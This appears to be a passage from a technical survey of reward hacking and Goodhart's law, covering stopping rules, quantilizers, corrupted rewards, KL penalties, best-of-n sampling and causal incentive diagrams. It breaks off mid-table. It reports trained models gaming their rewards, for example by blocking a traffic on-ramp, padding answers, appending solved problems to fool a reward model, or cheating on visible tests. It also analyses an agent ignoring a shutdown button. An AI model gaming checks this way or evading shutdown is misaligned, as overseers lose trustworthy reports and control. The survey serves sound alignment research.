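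In the three-option example, with θ = 65.2°, the threshold is 7.07. The slope is 7.79 on the first segment and 0.71 on the second, so the rule stops optimisation at the bend, where the true return is 4.26, instead of letting it fall to 0. If the true values were 0, 0 and 9, the rule would stop at the same point, and the agent would get 4.74 instead of 9. Both true rewards lie within 65.2° of the proxy, so a designer who knows only the angle has to accept 4.74 instead of 9 in the second case to avoid getting 0 in the first.

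The rule prevented a drop in every one of the paper's experiments, but it was expensive:

| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grids | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grids with a rewarded path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

The ranges cover the two ways of applying optimisation pressure. Stopping early lost all of the true reward in some runs and gained some in others. Among runs where the true return would have dropped, the paper's fitted line implies that stopping early broke even only when the drop would have been about 21% of the full range. Most drops were much smaller, so stopping early makes sense mainly when a drop would be unacceptable.

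The guarantee also depends on the bound θ. If the true angle is larger than θ, the agent may do as badly as if it had never stopped. If θ is too large, the agent stops too soon. The paper suggests estimating the angle from the data behind a learned reward, or from occasional expert evaluations of the true reward. It also describes an algorithm for designers who can obtain increasingly accurate approximations of the true reward. The algorithm improves the proxy whenever the next step becomes risky, and provably ends at the optimal policy for the true reward.

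### Measurements on trained systems

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is an early systematic study of trained agents. It uses nine flawed proxies in four environments: simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and the Atari game Riverraid. As the networks got larger, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it fell abruptly at a certain network size. In the traffic simulator, small networks learned to merge onto the highway, while larger ones blocked the on-ramp, the same hack that Laidlaw and colleagues describe. Extrapolating from the small networks would not have predicted this change. The networks are tiny by present standards, so the study is evidence that sudden falls happen, but not of the size at which they happen in current models.

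The experiment closest to the theory varied the number of training steps in Riverraid, using a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward first rose with the proxy, then fell as training continued.

Two other experiments fit the theory less well. Pan and colleagues gave the traffic agent finer control over its acceleration and the pandemic agent more accurate information about infections. In both cases, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. An agent can therefore do worse on the true reward without getting closer to the optimum on the proxy.

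Researchers have found the same rise and fall in language models. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Gao and colleagues (2023) used a fixed reward model in place of human judges, and the scores it gave rose and then declined as training moved the language model further from its original behaviour. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar curve for methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model.

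More recent work reports this in practical training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that earned reward for searching, citing sources and following a format. Its training score reached about 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The account dates this divergence to step 1,000 in one place and step 1,302 in another. Doubling the maximum output length didn't help, and the account attributes the problem to the structure of the reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. With a preference reward model alone, the reward kept rising but performance on external benchmarks eventually declined. When another language model periodically looked for bad habits and wrote penalties for them, training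 could continue for longer and gave better results, so how much optimisation is safe depends on the proxy.

Whether and when cheating starts also depends on the model. In the reinforcement learning runs of *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models began to cheat when their true reward levelled off, two others began when it dropped, and some never cheated. The models that did cheat did so less often on harder programming problems, where 10% to 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. The paper attributes this to successful hacks also being harder to carry out on harder problems, which is one way limited ability can reduce hacking.

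Reward hacking can begin very late in training. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model that compared research ideas stopped explaining its reasoning after about 23,000 training steps and produced only nine tokens per answer. Its reward recovered to roughly its earlier level, so it apparently still chose the right idea about as often as before. The paper calls this reward hacking, but it has no separate measure of the true reward.

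Hacking can also appear early in training, as *Chart-RVR* (2025) reports it usually did when training models to reason about charts. For example, a model would repeat identical steps to earn a reward for length. This could cause a sudden collapse from which the model never recovered, so stopping such a run halfway would have been too late. The remedy was to change the reward to give partial credit for moderate lengths and penalise filler.

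### Why some proxies fail from the start

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows how both patterns can arise. The paper reports no new experiments on language models. Its main illustration is an exact calculation for a system with five possible outputs and two alternative proxies:

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
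| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates outputs that are rare at the start, and proxy B overrates the most common one. The system follows a weighted Boltzmann policy, picking each output with probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(λ × proxy). Optimisation of the proxy increases as λ rises from 0 to 20.

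Under proxy A, the expected true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. Under proxy B, it falls from the start. Wahi also tries a more limited form of optimisation to represent editing a prompt. It can shift probability only along one fixed scale, and only up to a limit. Under proxy A, this method ends with a true reward of 0.60, higher than the 0.40 of the more flexible method at λ = 20. Under proxy B, the limit does not prevent the fall, and the true reward ends at 0.04.

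The covariance rule from the previous section explains the difference. Under the starting probabilities, the covariance of the proxy and true rewards is about +0.10 for proxy A and −0.03 for proxy B, so the true reward at first rises under A and falls under B. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition requires a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward under the base policy, so B would not count as a proxy. A designer can check the sign of the correlation before training, given a sample of the system's outputs and a reliable measure of their true value, but cannot tell from a positive result where the true reward will peak.

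Sometimes the true reward stays the same as the proxy increases. Wahi cites a production system in which a revised prompt raised an automated judge's pass rate for the system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

Optimising less therefore doesn't reliably reduce hacking. It helps when the proxy and the true reward rise together at first and training stops before they diverge, but it does harm when the true reward would have kept rising, as it would have in most of the runs in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. With a proxy like B, any optimisation lowers the true reward. The proxy score alone can't distinguish these cases. In an extreme example from *ScalePRM* (2025), models learned to append unrelated, already solved problems to their answers. The reward model gave them perfect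 scores while their accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. Only the test accuracy revealed the problem. To stop training at the right moment, a designer needs a measure like this, or at least a trustworthy bound on the angle.

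## Guarantees for agents that are deliberately kept from optimising fully

A designer who can't tell when to stop training can instead limit how far the agent's behaviour departs from behaviour people already trust. Several theorems give guarantees for such agents. Most of these guarantees depend on the agent not optimising fully, so they weaken as the designer lets it optimise more.

### Quantilizers

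Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016. The designer supplies a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it approaches a maximiser.

Drawing from the top fraction q means discarding the rest of the distribution and scaling up what remains by 1/q. If an action a has base probability γ(a), the quantilizer therefore takes it with probability

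P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Multiplying both sides by any cost that is never negative, and adding up over all actions, gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ expected cost of the base distribution / q.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises Taylor's result as follows. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most 10 times as much expected harm as the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times as much. If the base distribution leads to disaster once in a million choices, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000. If q is one in a million, the bound on the probability of disaster reaches 1 and no longer limits it.

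The designer only has to know that dangerous actions are rare under the base distribution, not which actions they are. *When to use quantilization* describes the original setting as one where anything the utility function leaves out can only make the outcome worse.

Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same limit on cost achieves higher expected utility. Any single action could be the dangerous one, so a strategy that is safe in every case must keep each action's probability at or below γ(a)/q. Within that limit, a strategy maximises expected utility by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as it can, as a quantilizer does.

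The best q depends on the cost. Suppose the utilities of the base actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a disaster costs 200 and has a one-in-a-million probability under the base distribution. The base distribution's expected cost is 0.0002. A quantilizer has an average utility of 1 − q/2 and an expected cost of at most 0.0002/q, so the guaranteed net value is highest at q = 0.02, where it is 0.98. At q = 0.0002 the average utility is higher, but the guaranteed net value is about zero.

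A plain satisficer has no such bound, because it may take a disastrous action every time if that action clears its threshold. MIRI also mentions the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since this can be a very effective way to clear a threshold. A quantilizer is unlikely to do so if doing so is rare under the base distribution. A satisficer gains the same protection if it draws actions from the base distribution until one clears its threshold, because it is then a quantilizer with q equal to the base probability of clearing the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers q.

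MIRI says quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Repetition can weaken the bound, as an invented example shows. Suppose a disaster requires three specific actions in a row, each with a base probability of 1%. Under the base distribution, it happens once in a million attempts. But a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses separately at each step will cause it every time if those actions rank highest. If it chooses once among complete three-step plans, the probability is at most one in 10,000. In the earlier Boltzmann example, by contrast, choosing step by step was safer.

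An agent also sometimes can't be both a quantilizer and ε-optimal. Suppose all actions within Δ of the best have a combined base probability of p. An ε-optimal agent must take one of them with probability at least 1 − ε/Δ, while a quantilizer does so with probability at most p/q. If p is one in a million and q = 0.01, the quantilizer's probability is at most 1 in 10,000. Being imperfect is therefore not enough for the cost bound to apply to an agent, because an ε-optimal agent can still take actions that the base distribution almost never takes.

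### Corrupted rewards

A designer without a trusted base distribution may still know that only a few states give misleading rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies this case. Its corrupt reward MDP has a true reward for each state and a corruption function that determines the reward the agent observes there. For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The paper measures an agent by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the environment.

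Everitt and colleagues show that if any true reward between 0 and 1 and any corruption function are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem. To prove it, take any environment and replace each true reward r with 1 − r, then change the corruption function so that the agent observes the same rewards as before. The agent can't distinguish the two environments, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true returns over t steps add up to t. Its two regrets therefore add up to the difference between the best and worst possible returns, which is the worst policy's regret, so at least one of them is half that or more. Neither better optimisation nor deliberate restraint can get an agent below this bound.

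Further assumptions make the problem easier. At most k of the N states are corrupt, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. High true rewards are also common, with at least half the states at 1/2 or more, at least a tenth at 0.9 or more, and so on. An agent that maximises observed reward can still do almost as badly as possible. With 1,000 states, two of them corrupt, it can lose 0.999 per step out of a maximum of 1. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true reward can lose just as much, because it may have no way to learn which states are corrupt.

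Their solution is an agent that explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. In the worst case k of these states are corrupt and worth nothing, so its average true reward is at least

δ × (1 − k / ((1 − δ)N)).

The best choice is δ = 1 − √(k/N), which limits the regret per step to 1 − (1 − √(k/N))². With two corrupt states in 1,000, δ is about 0.955 and the regret is at most 0.087. If the designer raises δ to 0.998, only two states may clear the threshold, and both could be corrupt, so the guarantee disappears.

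This agent is a satisficer that chooses at random, like the one that hacked half the time in the safe-or-hack example. Its guarantee is useful here only because far more of the acceptable states are sound than corrupt.

The agent also has to randomise over states rather than actions. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one action leads to a sound state with a reward just below 1. Many others lead to a single corrupt state, where the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is 0. A Boltzmann agent spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state at any temperature, because so many actions lead there. An agent that chooses at random between the two states goes to each one half of the time. Sampling from high-scoring policies can fail for the same reason, since many policies may collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues give a general version that avoids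 this by making sure the sampled policies earn their rewards in different states, but they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

Better data can make randomisation unnecessary. This works when the agent can learn about a state's reward while in a different state, for example by asking a person in the kitchen about the shower. If it can observe every state's reward from a state known to be safe, it can work out the true reward. It can also do so by majority vote if it can observe each state's reward from more than 2k states. In either case, the average regret of an agent that maximises expected true reward shrinks to zero, and more optimisation doesn't weaken this guarantee.

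### Penalising distance from a reference policy

Developers of language models commonly use a different kind of restraint. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the model on a reward learned from human judgements and subtract a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy π₀:

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a)/π₀(a)).

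For a single choice, such as choosing a whole response to a prompt, the agent maximises E[R] − β × KL(π, π₀), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Define

π_β(a) = π₀(a) × exp(R(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(a) × exp(R(a)/β) over all options. Solving this for R(a) and substituting the result into the objective gives

E[R] − β × KL(π, π₀) = β × ln Z − β × KL(π, π_β).

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π_β is the unique optimum. π_β is a Boltzmann policy relative to the reference, with temperature β. If the reference is uniformly random, π_β is an ordinary Boltzmann policy. The system in Wahi's five-output example also follows this formula, with λ = 1/β.

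This identity also covers agents that optimise the penalised objective imperfectly. A policy within ε of the maximum satisfies KL(π, π_β) ≤ ε/β. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event under the two policies differs by at most √(ε/(2β)). In the safe-or-hack example without a penalty, a loss of 0.01 was enough for the agent to go from never hacking to always hacking. With β = 0.1, the same loss can change the probability of hacking by at most 22 percentage points. With β = 0.005, the limit is 100 points. So for a fixed β, conclusions about π_β hold approximately for policies that are close to optimal, but keeping the same limit under a weaker penalty requires a smaller ε.

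If the rewards lie in a range of width w, the optimal policy also resembles a quantilizer, because no option is more than exp(w/β) times as likely as under the reference. With w = 1 and β = 0.2, this factor is about 148, so an action with a reference probability of one in a million has a probability of at most 148 in a million. For β below about 0.07 the bound is useless. (These two bounds are short deductions from the formula and not published theorems about reward hacking.)

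### Guarantees from a correlated proxy

The bounds so far limit how often the agent does unusual things. Laidlaw and colleagues go further and give conditions under which the true reward improves. Let r be the positive correlation with the true reward, under the reference policy, that their definition of a proxy requires. Scale the visit counts so that they add up to 1, and measure each reward's gain over the reference policy in units of its standard deviation under that policy. Then

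true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r.

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the ratio of the agent's visit counts to the reference policy's, averaged over the agent's visits, minus 1. The bound holds for any policy, optimal or not, that goes only where the reference policy sometimes goes.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case over all true rewards with the same correlation:

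true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²).

This has a geometric explanation. In standardised units, the true reward equals r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a component uncorrelated with the proxy. The agent's change in visits is a vector of length √χ², and its part along the proxy has length equal to the proxy gain. So the part that points against the uncorrelated component has length at most √(χ² − proxy gain²).

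The newer bound is always at least as strong as the older one, and both become positive when the proxy gain exceeds √(1 − r²) × √χ². Since √(1 − r²) is the sine of the angle whose cosine is r, this condition is in effect the stopping condition from *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, with distances weighted by the reference policy's visits.

To see where the guarantee ends, suppose r = 0.8, the agent makes a single choice, and the proxy is normally distributed under the reference policy. For the KL-regularised agent, with β in standard deviations of the proxy, the bounds are:

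| β | Proxy gain | χ² | True gain guaranteed by Laidlaw and colleagues | True gain guaranteed by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.72 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | 8.49 | −0.31 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 53.6 | −2.99 | −2.63 |

Once the proxy has gained about 1.3 standard deviations, neither bound rules out a loss of true reward, though the true reward may still be rising. For example, if the two rewards are jointly normal, the true gain is 0.8 times the proxy gain however far the agent optimises.

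The correlation also doesn't constrain the reward in places the reference policy never visits. Liu and colleagues point out that the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low. To use either bound, a designer has to know r or assume a value for it.

Current RLHF practice penalises the agent at each step for choosing differently from a reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no such penalty can provide a lower bound on the true reward, because small differences in action can add up to large differences in where the agent ends up. In their glucose simulator, an agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. If a whole response to a prompt counts as one action, as in ordinary chatbot training, penalising differences in action is equivalent to penalising differences in where the agent ends up.

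In that simulator, the reference policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands), and unrestrained training on the proxy lowered it to −599.0. Training with a χ² penalty on actions gave −74.8, while the same penalty on visits gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward itself. Both penalty results use the best strength for that method, and a designer who couldn't measure the true reward would have had to guess it.

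### When the errors have heavy tails

The derivation of π_β assumed that Z is finite. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show what can happen when Z is infinite. They write the proxy as the true utility plus an error, and ask how often the error is extremely large under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the proxy is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target reward and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy has an average proxy reward above the target and a KL divergence from the reference policy below the limit.

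Such a policy behaves almost like the reference, but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous error. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1. A policy could raise the chance of an error above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵. This would add about 15 to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence from the reference of about 0.0003. If the error instead exceeded x with probability e^(−x), a similar gain would require a KL divergence of about 10.

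If true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference has almost the same average true utility as the reference. The agent's proxy reward can then grow without bound with no gain in true utility. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although training does not make average true utility much worse.

This doesn't contradict the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues, which uses χ² divergence. The policy in the example has a very small KL divergence, but its χ² divergence is about 100 million. A heavy-tailed reward can also have infinite variance, and then the correlation r isn't defined and their bound doesn't apply.

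The result is the opposite when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if true utility is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average utility grows without limit as β approaches zero. exp(R/β) splits into a factor for the utility and a factor for the error, so when the two are independent and Z is finite, the agent achieves the same distribution of true utility as if it had optimised that utility directly with the same β, and more optimisation is always better.

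Kwa and colleagues find the same division for an agent that draws from the reference distribution until the proxy exceeds a threshold, which makes it a quantilizer. If the proxy's errors are independent of true utility and have sufficiently heavy tails, and utility has much lighter tails, the agent's average utility first rises with the threshold and then falls back to the reference level. It can't drop below that level, because options with higher utility are more likely to pass. If the errors are independent with tails lighter than any exponential, and true utility has no upper limit, average utility grows without limit as the threshold rises.

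They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model looked approximately normal, which suggests light tails. Its scores on random text were harder to classify. A search for text with extreme scores found none worth exploiting, since using the highest-scoring example 1% of the time would have added less than 0.03 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. These results are somewhat reassuring about those two models, but not about current reward models or other sources of reward. Kwa and colleagues think errors are probably not independent of true utility in practice. They also note that the catastrophic policies, which a bounded reward rules out, are only one family with high scores, and that training may not find them.

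### Choosing the best of n responses

Best-of-n sampling uses the proxy to select responses without training the language model on it. The model writes n responses, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. No response can be more than n times as likely as it would be in a single sample, so the method obeys the same bound on expected harm as a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) builds on an analysis by Huang and colleagues, who showed that the regret of best-of-n (the true reward it loses) can grow in proportion to e√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where e is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's responses. For example, suppose 1% of responses are worthless but have a flaw that makes the reward model score them 1 too high, above every other response. Then e is only 0.1, but the system picks a flawed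 response 4% of the time with n = 4 and 63% of the time with n = 100.

No method that samples and scores responses can avoid such losses entirely. Huang and colleagues proved that for any such method there is a case where the regret is at least ¼ × e√C. C measures how far the base model is from the better policy used for comparison, and equals 1 when they are the same. Unlike the loss from best-of-n, this lower bound doesn't grow with n.

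Jain and colleagues propose adding random noise to each score before picking the highest. They use noise from the Gumbel distribution, with a scale σ. As n grows, the probability of each response approaches the base probability times exp(score/σ), so this is the KL-regularised policy again, with β = σ. (The noise also protects the privacy of the people whose judgements trained the reward model.) For large n, their bound on the regret is, up to a constant,

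σC + e²/σ + e√C.

Too much noise wastes the information in the scores, while too little lets the system exploit their errors. The best noise scale is σ = e/√C, which brings the regret within a constant factor of the lower bound.

The theorem assumes that the true reward is bounded, that C is finite and that the reward model's errors are normally distributed under the base model. It also requires n to be at least on the order of exp((R_max + e)/σ), where R_max is the highest possible true reward. With e = 0.35, C = 2 and the best σ, this means a few hundred responses if R_max is 1, but over two billion if R_max is 5. A second method by Jain and colleagues, which uses χ² regularisation, avoids this exponential requirement.

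The designer also can't calculate the best σ without knowing C, which is generally unknown. Jain and colleagues claim that privacy does no harm whenever it requires no more noise than the best σ. Their bound supports this only if the designer adds noise up to the best σ, because the term e²/σ is larger when there is less noise.

In their experiments with two language models and four reward models, plain best-of-n got worse beyond a certain n, while the noisy versions did not. However, normally distributed errors are light-tailed. If the errors had heavy tails, the largest error among n responses would outgrow noise of any fixed scale as n increased, and the noisy versions would behave like plain best-of-n.

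## Incentives read from causal diagrams

A designer can also trace how an agent's decision leads to its reward, to find which parts of the world the agent could gain from influencing and which observations it could gain from using. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove theorems for identifying these incentives directly from a causal diagram. They define incentives by what optimal policies do and give no version for ε-optimal policies, so the arguments and numbers below about imperfect agents are not from the paper.

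### Chance, decision and utility nodes

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows. The decision node represents the agent's choice, the utility nodes represent the quantities whose sum the agent maximises, and the chance nodes represent everything else. An arrow means that the node it leaves directly affects the node it enters, and the arrows never form a loop. Arrows into the decision node, called information links, show what the agent observes before it chooses.

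One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends posts. The decision is which posts to show, and the utility is the number of clicks. The system observes a model of the user's original opinions. The posts can affect clicks by two routes, directly and by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the system to use only the direct route.

A full model consists of a diagram, the possible values of each variable, and the rules that determine those values. Many models fit the same diagram, including some where opinions strongly affect clicks and others where the effect is slight. A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one model that fits it has the incentive.

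The theorems cover diagrams with a single decision. An MDP can be represented this way by treating the choice of a whole policy as the one decision, but Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that we can then no longer say which step an incentive belongs to.

### Three incentives and their criteria

A variable has value of information if the agent could achieve a higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve someone's fitness. The best intake depends on physical activity, which the system can't observe, but it can observe a step count. Both the step count and physical activity have value of information. An estimate of walking distance calculated only from the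 step count has none, because it adds no information to the step count.

The graphical criterion uses d-separation to test whether information can flow along a path from X to a utility node that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. The path may run against the arrows, since effects carry information about their causes. An observed variable blocks the path if it is the middle of a causal chain or a common cause of its two neighbours on the path. A variable that both its neighbours affect blocks the path unless the agent observes it or one of its effects. In the fitness example, the step count blocks the path from the walking estimate to physical activity.

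A policy responds to a variable X if forcing X to take some other value would change the decision in at least one possible case. X has a response incentive "if all optimal policies respond to X". The diagram admits a response incentive on X if a directed path (one that follows the arrows) still leads from X to the decision after every information link from an observation without value of information is deleted.

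The paper applies this to a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the example, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's grades, but gender affects neither. The link from gender to the prediction disappears, while the path from race through high school remains. The diagram therefore admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

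An instrumental control incentive concerns what the agent can achieve by influencing a variable X. *Incentives from a causal perspective* explains the definition using two imagined copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The agent has the incentive if changing the first copy would change expected utility.

Formally, let U be the agent's utility, and let U_{X_d} be its utility if X took the value it would have had under decision d while everything else followed the agent's actual policy. There is an instrumental control incentive on X in a given situation if, "for all optimal policies",

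E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U],

where both expectations are conditional on what the agent observes. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give an earlier version that spells out the remaining conditions: the situation must have positive probability, and the inequality must hold for at least one alternative decision d.

The diagram admits this incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The decision must be able to influence X, and X must be able to influence utility. As Carey and colleagues note, a chess program would always benefit if its opponent resigned at once, but this doesn't shape its play if it cannot cause the resignation.

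### When the diagram rules an incentive out

If a causal diagram has no path from the decision through X to utility, no agent can affect utility by changing X. Either no path leads from the decision to X, so the agent can't change X, or no path leads from X to utility, so changing X doesn't affect utility. U_{X_d} therefore equals U under every policy, and the proof in *Agent Incentives* begins by taking "any policy". The result holds for ε-optimal, Boltzmann, satisficing and random agents, although the definition mentions only optimal ones.

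However, the guarantee covers only what the agent can gain through X. The agent may still change X by accident, and the paper explicitly excludes side effects from its definition. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) adds a separate concept, the impact incentive, which covers influence on a variable whether useful to the agent or only a side effect.

A similar guarantee holds for value of information. If the diagram shows that an observation is useless given the agent's other observations, then for any policy that uses it, there is another that ignores it but takes each action with the same probability given the other observations. The two policies have the same expected utility because the useless observation doesn't change how the actions compare. An agent can therefore reach any level of performance without the observation that it could reach with it.

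An imperfect agent may still perform better or worse with the observation than without it. *Incentives from a causal perspective* notes that comparing the two situations makes sense only if the decision-maker adapts appropriately to each. If an agent scores within ε of the best achievable in both, its gain from a new observation is within ε of the true value of information. For example, if observing the step count raises the best achievable fitness score from 0.60 to 0.70, an agent with ε = 0.02 gains between 0.08 and 0.12. The agent's score could rise or fall by up to 0.02 with a useless observation.

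The absence of a response incentive is a much weaker result. By definition, it means only that at least one optimal policy ignores X. The proof constructs such a policy by making an optimal one act as if each useless observation always had the same value. Other optimal policies may still respond to X, and so may suboptimal ones.

A decision is counterfactually unfair to someone if changing a sensitive attribute, such as their gender, would have changed the decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are unfair in this sense exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. If the incentive is absent, some optimal policy is fair, but the university may have trained a different one.

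Suppose all applicants come from one school, half of them are women, and 55% of the men and 55% of the women will get a high grade. The predictor scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The optimal policy predicts a high grade for everyone and scores 0.55 in expectation, while predicting a low grade for everyone would score 0.45. A predictor within ε = 0.02 of the optimal score can predict low grades for 40% of the women and none of the men, so it can discriminate by gender even though the diagram rules out a response incentive on gender.

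The ε/Δ bound limits how often this can happen. The gap Δ is 0.1, so the predictor can give the worse prediction to at most 20% of applicants, and this share shrinks to zero as ε does. There is no bound if the two predictions are equally good. For example, if exactly half the men and half the women will get high grades, a predictor that predicts high grades for every man and low grades for every woman is exactly optimal.

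Unlike some other approximately optimal agents, a Boltzmann agent ignores useless observations at any temperature. Such an observation can only shift the values of all actions by the same amount, as potential shaping does, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice probabilities. This assumes that the agent knows the exact values. A system that estimates them from limited data may find a chance correlation, such as one between gender and grades, and act on it.

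A satisficing agent can respond to a useless observation even if it computes the value of each option exactly. *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes a Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn after seeing the weather forecast and whether his newspaper has arrived. The newspaper is useless for this decision. Suppose he enjoys reading it, which adds 0.5 to his utility whether or not he waters. When the forecast is sunny and there is no newspaper, watering is worth 0.8 and not watering is worth 0.2. If he accepts any option worth at least 0.6, he accepts only watering. If the newspaper has arrived, the options are worth 1.3 and 0.7, so he accepts both and may not water the lawn.

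A designer who wants a guarantee for imperfect agents can use a stricter criterion, which requires that the full diagram, with no links deleted, have no directed path from X to the decision. No policy can then respond to X. *Agent Incentives* suggests removing the high school from the predictor's inputs, which cuts the only path from race to the prediction. This protects against unfairness with respect to race however far the predictor is from optimal, but it reduces accuracy. Removing gender as well does not reduce achievable accuracy, because gender was useless for the prediction.

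### The size of an incentive

An incentive's strength determines how close to optimal an agent must be before it is sure to act on the incentive. For a behaviour that every optimal policy shows, this strength is the gap δ from the earlier test for theorems, which is the best achievable utility minus the best utility without the behaviour. Every ε-optimal policy with ε below δ shows the behaviour at least some of the time. In a finite model δ is always positive, because a best policy without the behaviour exists and isn't optimal. For value of information, δ is the best utility with the observation minus the best utility without it.

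A diagram can't supply δ, because it shows only that some compatible model has the incentive. To prove that the response criterion is complete, the paper builds a model in which the best policy earns 1 and any policy that doesn't respond to X earns 0. Multiplying every utility in this model by 0.001 reduces δ to 0.001, and the new model still fits the diagram. So however small ε is, there is a compatible model in which an ε-optimal agent can ignore X. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't help to compare the strength of different incentives, and *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes graphical analysis as making only a "binary distinction".

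An incentive can be small because the situation it applies to is rare. The paper mentions that a designer may want an agent to have an incentive to respond to a shutdown button. Suppose someone presses the button in one episode out of 1,000. The agent earns 1 if it shuts down when someone presses the button or carries on when nobody does, and 0 otherwise. The best policy earns 1. The best policy that ignores the button always carries on and earns 0.999 on average, so δ is 0.001. An agent with ε = 0.0005 must obey at least half the presses, but an agent with ε = 0.001 may ignore the button completely.

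A Boltzmann agent at temperature 0.1 almost always obeys if it chooses after seeing the button. It does far worse if it makes a single choice among whole policies, as in the earlier example with twenty-step plans. Just under half the time, it picks the policy that ignores the button.

The designer could increase δ by rewarding obedience more. If the reward for shutting down after a press were 100 instead of 1, δ would be 0.1. But if the agent can influence whether anyone presses the button, the larger reward also gives it a strong reason to get the button pressed. The diagram would then contain a path from the decision through the button to utility, so strengthening the response incentive would also strengthen an instrumental control incentive.

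In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a related theorem with an explicit regret term. They consider an agent that keeps its regret low under a large set of changes to its environment. For almost all tasks of the kind they study, the agent's policies are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment. The model's error is zero if the agent is optimal and grows linearly with regret when regret is small. They assume that the agent's decision does not affect utility through its effects on the environment, so the theorem doesn't apply to a recommender that changes its users' opinions.

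### A recommender that can shift opinions

Suppose a recommender chooses between two posts. The opinion-shifting post earns 0.60 clicks on average, but it would earn only 0.55 if it didn't change the user's opinions. The neutral post earns an average of 0.58 from any user.

An optimal agent always shows the shifting post. If that post left the user's opinions as the neutral post does, the agent's expected clicks would fall from 0.60 to 0.55, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinions. Shifting opinions adds 0.05 expected clicks, but δ is only 0.02, because an agent that gives up shifting opinions can show the neutral post instead.

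| Agent | Chance of showing the opinion-shifting post |
|---|---|
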